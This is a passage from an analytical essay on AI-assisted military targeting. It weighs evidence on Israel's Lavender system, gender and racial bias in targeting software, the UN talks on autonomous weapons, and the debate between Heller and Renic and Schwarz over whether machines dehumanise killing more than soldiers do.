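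Lavender's reported accuracy of 90% is the share of people it marked whom intelligence staff judged to be affiliated with Hamas, based on a check of several hundred. This is a different measure from the 90% in the example. If that share held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were not affiliated. The number who were not fighters may well have been higher, because lowering the score needed for a strike brings in weaker matches, and because not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter.

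### Correct the bias or restrict the weapon?

Reformers think militaries can reduce such errors. Chandler recommends a gender review of each military AI system, in which its developers would explain how it represents and responds to gender and what they have done to prevent harm. She wants developers to be held responsible for the results, and systems that could worsen gender-based harm to be suspended or banned. In a later fact sheet, *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, UNIDIR also recommends more representative data, regular audits, and training for everyone who builds or uses the weapons. It wants gender reviews to become part of the legal reviews that states already carry out on new weapons.

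UNIDIR is particularly worried that software might mistake civilian men for combatants or fail to recognise women as human. Correcting the second error would help women if the system is used to count civilians before a strike, but could hurt them if it is used to find people to attack.

The case for testing is strong because software that works in one place can fail in another. Chandler describes ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that researchers used to train and test image recognition. More than half the pictures came from the United States and Britain, and under 3% from China and India. The accuracy of image-recognition models fell from 97% to between 50% and 55% when researchers tried them on photographs of objects at odd angles and in cluttered rooms, and battlefields are at least as cluttered.

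Most of the evidence about bias, however, comes from civilian software, and some of it is old. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those results changed how people thought about face analysis, but they don't show what errors a system would make today. UNIDIR cites a 2021 review of 133 AI systems from various sectors, which found gender bias in 44% and both gender and racial bias in 26%. This makes bias in military systems likely but doesn't show its size or direction.

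Only militaries can supply the missing numbers. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, a short essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman points out that the United States and its allies do not publish what outsiders would need to assess their targeting systems. Audits would help here only if someone outside the chain of command could see the results.

Suchman's deeper disagreement with the reformers is that removing the bias would leave the violence in place. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a feminist peace organisation, shares this view. Suchman accepts that armed forces have valid reasons to exist, but wants governments to move money from AI weapons to diplomacy and de-escalation. A reformer can reply that wars will go on in the meantime, and that a system that wrongly flags 100 civilians is better than one that wrongly flags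 490. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, would add that human soldiers are biased too.

The reformers' reply works if the number of attacks stays the same, but by the officers' account it did not in Gaza. The army gave Lavender sweeping approval because it had passed an accuracy test, and officers then stopped examining the evidence against each junior target. An army that cut its error rate from 20% to 10% while going from 1,000 targets to 10,000 would wrongly mark 1,000 people instead of 200. Reformers could fairly answer that Lavender's test was a bad one. A proper audit would have checked whether the people marked were fighters, and the army would have had to repeat it whenever officers lowered the score needed to mark someone. Still, the case suggests that a good test result can be dangerous unless somebody also limits how the army may use it.

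Chandler's discussion of one exercise shows the limits of testing. American military cadets trained small robotic tanks with spears to attack red balloons, which stood for enemy fighters, and to spare balloons of other colours. Some cadets' tanks learned to turn away from civilians, while others stabbed balloons of every colour. Better training could fix that, but as Chandler says, real fighters often have no such marking, and somebody would have to decide which data showed who was a soldier. She and Suchman agree on this, and it is one reason to place tighter restrictions on systems that target people than on systems that target objects such as missiles or ships.

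### Bias in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A draft of the group's 2019 report included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. The next version left it out, and South Africa and Canada asked why. In May 2023 the Philippines wanted the report to spell out the risks of racial and gender bias, and Mexico wanted states to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The final text encouraged measures to reduce "unintended bias" but did not mention race or gender. In 2024 a group of states submitted a working paper on how to address bias.

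Most states have shown less interest. Of the 45 whose submissions appear in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, 15 mentioned algorithmic, racial, gender or data bias, while 40 stressed human control. The United States said in its submission that humanitarian law already provides the framework for these weapons. In 2017 it had proposed aiming prohibitions at intentional wrongdoing, and described unintended consequences as "mere accidents" that do not break the law. That position fits a single missile malfunction much better than software that repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same kind of person.

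*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal status open.

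Even a binding treaty might not cover the systems Israel used in Gaza. The talks are about autonomous weapons, and Lavender is not one, because an officer still approved each strike. If listening for a man's voice for 20 seconds counts as human intervention, an army could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons and still choose its targets this way.

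## Does targeting by machine dehumanise people more than targeting by soldiers?

An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target had little time to think about the person he was approving for attack. Some defenders of autonomous weapons would not regret this, because they see human feeling as a cause of war crimes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of killing in war, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, accept that soldiers have often murdered out of rage, fear and hatred. But they think this argument overlooks killing that was cold, organised and routine, including some of the worst in modern history, and they expect autonomous weapons to make that kind more likely.

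### The argument from history

Renic and Schwarz worry about what they call "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and killing them efficiently become the main aims. They don't object to organising violence in itself, which armies have always done.

This harms the people targeted, they argue, because people can do nothing to get out of a category officials have put them in. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and they cleared women and children from the land. In the Nazi camps, coloured triangles marked prisoners as Jews, political prisoners, homosexuals or members of other categories. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, ran the war by numbers, above all the body count.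 This gave soldiers a reason to kill anyone they suspected, which could be anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes.

The people who do the killing change too. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who named three processes that weaken moral restraint. Under authorisation, people hand over their judgement to whoever gave the order. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so each person attends to the details and has few occasions to ask whether the killing is right. Dehumanisation deprives the victims of human status, and eventually the killers also stop acting as people with values of their own.

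Renic and Schwarz find all three in the US drone programme. Officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed senior terrorists, but standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice". An intelligence source recalled that analysts stopped using a hunted person's name and thought of him as a "selector", their word for an identifier such as a phone number.

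On this account, an autonomous weapon repeats the pattern. Its software recognises a person only as data that fit a category. Operators defer to it because they seldom understand how it works and assume its judgements are better than their own, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the job, so none of them has to feel responsible for the death. The time between detecting a target and firing can also shrink from minutes to seconds, which leaves little time to reconsider.

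Renic and Schwarz say that they are not equating these weapons with genocide, and that systematic killing is much older than the technology. Vietnam is probably the most important case in their argument. The Nazis already wanted to destroy the people they classified, so the classification served an existing purpose. In Vietnam, a way of measuring success seems to have led to killing that the official aims of the war did not require, and a modern army could make the same mistake. But people chose the targets in all these cases, so the history is good evidence about organisations and applies to software only by analogy.

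Race features more in the cases than in the argument. It is central to the Nazi persecution of Jews and obvious in the suspicion of Vietnamese clothing. The Boer War is an odd choice of colonial example, though, since most of the guerrillas were white settlers. Renic and Schwarz follow Kelman, who thought hostility, often along racialized lines, was a substantial part of mass killing but not its main cause.

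They do not analyse gender. Kitchener's drives fit poorly with the evidence from Uruzgan, where helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw women's clothes. Once an army treats a whole population as the enemy, being a woman may give little protection.

### Heller's case against the human soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Real soldiers do none of this reliably. He concludes that machines will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than people do, and that if they do, it would be wrong to reject them for not being human.

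He answers the charge of dehumanisation by pointing out that most modern killing is already impersonal. The crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below, and in a signature strike the attackers do not know whom they are killing. He also quotes another lawyer, Jens David Ohlin, who sees an advantage in a weapon that would kill without any motive of racial, religious or national discrimination.

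Heller's evidence on race comes from experiments on split-second decisions. People interpreting ambiguous behaviour tend to assume that someone similar to them thinks as they do, and to rely on stereotypes about someone who seems different. In the best-known experiments, reported in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues had people play a simple video game. Black and white men appeared against street scenes, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone, and players had less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Under a tight deadline, players shot unarmed Black men in about 3.3 of every 20 trials and unarmed white men in about 2.4.

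Heller describes the players as police officers, but the first experiment used 40 undergraduates and the last used members of the public. The other main study he cites, by Kevin Fleming and colleagues, tested American military cadets. The cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.

Everyone whom the participants had to judge in these studies was male, so the studies don't show whether people shoot men more readily than women. We would need to know that to understand the effect of the label "military-age male". Heller's discussion of stereotyping cites no other study that tests this.

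He also says that training can hardly correct such biases in combat, and cites pessimistic reviews by the US and Canadian militaries. Research on police officers is more mixed. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues compared police officers, including 124 from Denver, with members of the communities they served. Both groups reacted faster when a target fitted the racial stereotype, but only the members of the public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man. The researchers credited the officers' training, and an experiment in which they trained students supported this explanation.

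Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, also summarise earlier studies as showing that trained officers' bias tends to appear in the speed of their responses. But Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 208 German police officers and found a bias against Arab targets similar to that of civilians. They note that other studies of police found no bias, or even the reverse. Training can apparently stop a stereotype from causing a mistaken shot, but not reliably.

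It is also unclear how much we can learn about targeting from decisions made in under a second. The experiments resemble a soldier's choice at a checkpoint, whereas the Uruzgan crew watched the convoy for more than three hours. Heller's material on confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports an existing belief, is more relevant to slower decisions. In Kabul in 2021, the US military expected a suicide attack using a particular make and model of car, and a drone strike on a matching car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias.

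Heller is more convincing on fear and exhaustion, which machines do not have. In one study, anxious police officers shot almost a fifth of surrendering suspects, nearly double the rate of calm officers. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

But a machine can be racially biased without feeling anything. Correll and colleagues found that players' bias varied with how strongly they thought American culture linked Black people with danger, and not with their own prejudice. In the last experiment, Black and white players were equally biased. If a person can act on a stereotype without ill will, so can software that has learned the association from people's records. Ohlin's weapon would have no racist motives but could still kill more innocent people of one race than of another.

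### The 2025 exchange

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schwarz and Renic agree that soldiers are flawed but say Heller compares them with a perfect machine that nobody has built. They want to judge weapons by how militaries use them, and they cite a press report that people working with Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. They argue that designers of such systems put speed and volume first, and that approving targets at that pace is itself a mechanical act.

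This evidence concerns decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. It supports the claim that people in such a system exercise little judgement, but does not show how many of the targets were wrong. Forty-five seconds may be enough to assess a tank in open country, but is hardly enough to decide whether a man in a house is a fighter.

Schwarz and Renic also checked where Heller's figures on machine accuracy came from. One figure, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, came from a technology company's own material. Another, nearly 95% accuracy in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if both are correct, they are weak evidence of accuracy on a battlefield, where people hide and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors.

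In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that corporate claims should be treated with considerable scepticism, but he still defends the comparison between machines and soldiers. Critics say that training data never cover everything that might happen in war and that tests cannot show how a system will behave somewhere new. Heller replies that the same is true of soldiers. He argues that a machine can train on far more situations than a person can, and that no army can make its recruits truly fear death in an exercise. He adds that scientists have reduced bias in AI in several non-military settings.

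Biased software may be harder to correct in war than in lending. Engineers can correct a biased lending program by checking who repaid their loans. After an air strike, often nobody establishes whether the dead man was a fighter, so engineers may have no reliable data for correcting the targeting software.

Heller thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. He also argues that the law suits machines because it mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands. That is reasonable for a war between regular armies, but in Afghanistan insurgents wore no uniform, and soldiers used sex, age and clothing as substitutes. The arguments about gender and race therefore mainly concern the kind of war where Heller is least confident that machines will outperform people.

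Heller ends by saying that his own position is falsifiable, whereas his critics assume that humans will always be superior. This is partly fair, because Schwarz and Renic say that only a being who understands what death means should decide to kill, and no error rate could refute that. Heller objects that anyone who holds this view must reject a weapon even if it would save civilians. Schwarz and Renic don't quite say whether they accept that consequence. But they also predict that faster, more mechanical targeting will make war more brutal, which researchers could test. Heller, meanwhile, gives no date for his prediction, so its failure to come true by any given year would not disprove it.

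The lawyer Marta Bo thinks comparing humans with machines is a mistake. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she points out that many states plan to have people and AI work together. People choose and label the data and decide what counts as suspicious, and the software then influences which targets an officer considers. When the wrong person dies, it may be impossible to say whose error it was. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, so there is no clear standard for judging whether a machine does better.

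Heller answers that psychologists' experiments and records of soldiers' marksmanship give some idea of human error, and that some states, such as Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. If software helps people identify targets more accurately, he sees no reason to complain that it influences them.

Bo is right about systems like Lavender, where human assumptions went into the data and human checkers then missed the resulting errors. Her point changes what we should compare, but comparison is still possible. An army could compare the mistakes of officers who use the software with those of officers who do not, as long as it also counted any increase in the number of attacks.

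### Orders, stereotypes and the chance to refuse

Soldiers can dehumanise people without a machine. The Uruzgan crew turned families into a count of military-age males with little help from software, and Renic and Schwarz's examples show the same thing, so their claim has to be that machines make it worse. Their best reason is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a person, cannot relent. The bomber crew in Heller's example cannot see their victims, but they can refuse to fly. In a note on the drone programme, Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the dehumanising came mostly from policy, and that many accounts of the strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. People working in a dehumanising system can therefore be more humane than its rules. Heller thinks anger and stress in combat do far more harm than compassion does good. Neither side has figures for how often a soldier's hesitation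 saves a civilian or a soldier's anger kills one.

On Renic and Schwarz's view, removing every group bias would not solve the problem. A weapon that made equally few mistakes about men and women, or about Hazaras and Pashtuns, would still treat each of them as a pattern to match. This complaint differs from Wilcox's and Suchman's, and it applies to people of every race and sex. As Heller says, it also applies to a great deal of artillery and bombing. A machine can treat people as data but has no moral restraint to lose, so with a fully autonomous weapon, evidence of weakened restraint would have to come from the behaviour of the people who write the target profile and decide to launch.

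The profile also creates a problem for Heller's comparison. He insists that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they carry out targeting rules that people have set. In the same invented village, 20 of the 250 men of military age are fighters. If a commander's rule is to attack every man of military age, soldiers who refuse to attack one in ten would attack 225. A weapon that recognises these men perfectly would attack all 250, including 230 civilians. The machine has no fear, fatigue or prejudice of its own, but it does more harm because it applies the commander's stereotype without exception.

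Heller could fairly reply that such a rule is illegal, and that he asks whether machines comply with the law, not with orders. He wants "meaningful human certification" of these weapons to replace human control over them. To catch this fault, certifiers would have to examine the target profile as well as the sensors, and ask what evidence links each feature in the profile to being a fighter. That might be easier than detecting a soldier's stereotypes, because they could run the software on thousands of test cases before anyone used it. They would still need to know which people in those cases were fighters.
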